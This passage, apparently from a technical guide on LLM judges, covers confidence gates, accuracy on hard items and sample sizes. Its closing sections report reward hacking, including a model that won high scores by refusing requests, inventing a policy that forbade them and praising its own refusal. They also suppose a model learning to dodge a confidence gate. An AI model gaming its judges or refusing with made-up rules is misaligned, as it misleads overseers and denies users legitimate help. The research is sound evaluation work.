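Average accuracy rises by 0.1 points, so it doesn't show the loss on hard items. A bound on lost verdicts can hide that loss too. At the 0.95 threshold in the invented example, the gate lost 11 of 1,000 verdicts, which met the 2% target. If all 11 were among 100 hard items, the gate lost 11% of the verdicts on those items.

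Losses tend to be concentrated on hard items. Longer reasoning kept helping solvers on hard problems well after it had stopped helping on easy ones, and voting can raise the average while making results on the hard group worse. Dong and colleagues tested two models on GPQA-Diamond. Of the questions the models answered correctly with full reasoning, a tenth had no stable correct answer until after about 5,800 tokens with one model and 7,500 with the other. A budget short enough to save many tokens would lose most of these correct answers.

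The operator should therefore set a target for the hard items as well as for the average. If the groups of items can be identified without labels, as mathematics items usually can, each group can have its own threshold. Otherwise, a single threshold has to meet both targets.

### Defining hard items without the gate's confidence

Defining hard items as those on which the judge has low confidence makes any gate look safe. The gate escalates low-confidence items, so all the "hard" ones get more reasoning. Items the judge gets wrong with high confidence count as easy, even though they are the most important ones to catch in the test. Jev's confidence, for example, was very high on general prose, where its judgments were little better than chance.

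The operator can identify hard items with the same separate batch of quick verdicts used to grade difficulty for flip counts. With eight verdicts per item, for example, they could call an item hard if at least half are wrong.

Difficulty can also come from how the items are made. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test with 650 questions and two sets of six answers to each. The easy set uses answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard set takes all six from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. Graduate-level researchers averaged 7.3 minutes to compare an easy pair and 10.4 minutes to compare a hard one, which supports the division. An operator can make hard items the same way, by sampling several answers from one model, but still needs labels to measure accuracy.

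Those labels need checking, because people disagree about close comparisons. When different people saw the same SAGE pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. With labels that noisy, even a perfect judge would seem to make many errors. Two people should label each hard item independently, and a third should settle the disagreements. Items with answers that a program can check are better where possible.

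### How many hard items are enough

Suppose the operator compares the control with full reasoning on the same hard items, and a share $\psi$ of them is right under one and wrong under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of $d$, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,\psi}{d^2}$$

The table assumes that 20% of the hard items differ. The last column shows how many items an operator would have to label if only a tenth of them were hard and the operator could not identify those in advance.

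| Loss to detect | Hard items needed | Items in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 190 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 500 | 5,000 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 31,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 items would contain about 100 hard ones and have only a 56% chance of detecting the eight-point loss, so finding no significant loss is weak evidence that the control is safe. A better check is whether the lower bound on the difference stays within a stated margin, as in the procedure for choosing a budget.

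Collecting additional hard items is usually cheaper than labelling a large random sample, but the operator then has to weight each group by its share of real items when calculating the average accuracy. If half of the test items are hard but only a tenth of the real ones are, the average is 0.9 times the accuracy on easy items plus 0.1 times the accuracy on hard ones.

### What judges lose on close comparisons

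SAGE measures consistency rather than accuracy, by checking whether a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, contradicted itself on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. Two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, so at least 12.5% of its individual verdicts on hard pairs must have been wrong. The true share could be higher, because a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

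Without explanations, most judges, including many of the strong ones, became less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, mainly the weaker judges got worse. Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

The paper attributes this split to ability, but its scores make that doubtful. With explanations, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 46.7% of the hard pairs and Qwen3-30B on only 41.3%. DeepSeek-V3 may have lost less without explanations because they weren't helping it much. Its stability therefore doesn't show that strong judges can safely skip reasoning on hard items, and an operator can't predict the loss from a model's general reputation.

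Reusing criteria, like reasoning more, can make a judge steadier on close comparisons. In one paper, having the judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers reduced contradictions by 16.1%. This could reduce how much reasoning each verdict needs, though the paper didn't test that.

### Judges that train other models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when a judge with little reasoning supplies the reward for training. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b at high effort, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate its reasoning at low, medium and high effort. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

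| Effort | Mean reasoning tokens | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Next, they used the judges to train small language models. Models trained against the low-effort judge quickly earned high scores from it, but the reference judge scored them much lower. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge instead of improving. The medium-effort judge was more resistant to it, and the high-effort judge was the most resistant. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain part of its weakness. Since "high" effort meant fewer than 1,000 tokens, the result supports giving a judge some reasoning rather than a very long trace.

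Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted which judges would resist exploitation. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used written criteria for each task but scored without reasoning reached an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the high-effort judge. Models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

The high-effort judges could also be fooled. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned excellent scores from the reference judge by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that forbade it, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the popular benchmark Arena-Hard, where the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the outputs. More reasoning had prevented the reward hacking that the reference judge could detect, but the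 model could still learn tricks that fooled both judges.

More errors are acceptable when a judge is used only to rank systems. If one system is better on 60% of items and the judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, the better system still wins 58% of the comparisons. Biased errors are more dangerous, but the systems don't change in response to the verdicts.

In training, the judge's verdicts change the kind of item it is given later, so the upper bound no longer applies. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain something that the judge badly overrates. If the model writes eight answers to each prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the eight will contain it 7.7% of the time. That answer gets a high reward, which makes similar answers more likely in the next round. A 1% error rate measured before training can therefore become much higher during it.

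A judge used for training therefore needs a lower error target, especially on hard items, and a test on outputs from a model already trained against it. A short trial run can provide these outputs. If the judge's scores keep rising while a different judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the first judge. People should also read a sample of the outputs, because the same exploit may work on both judges.

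A confidence gate may add another weakness, although neither risk-control study tested this. The model being trained could learn to write answers that get a confident quick verdict and so never reach the longer reasoning that might expose them. Sending a random share of accepted answers to full reasoning throughout training would help catch this.
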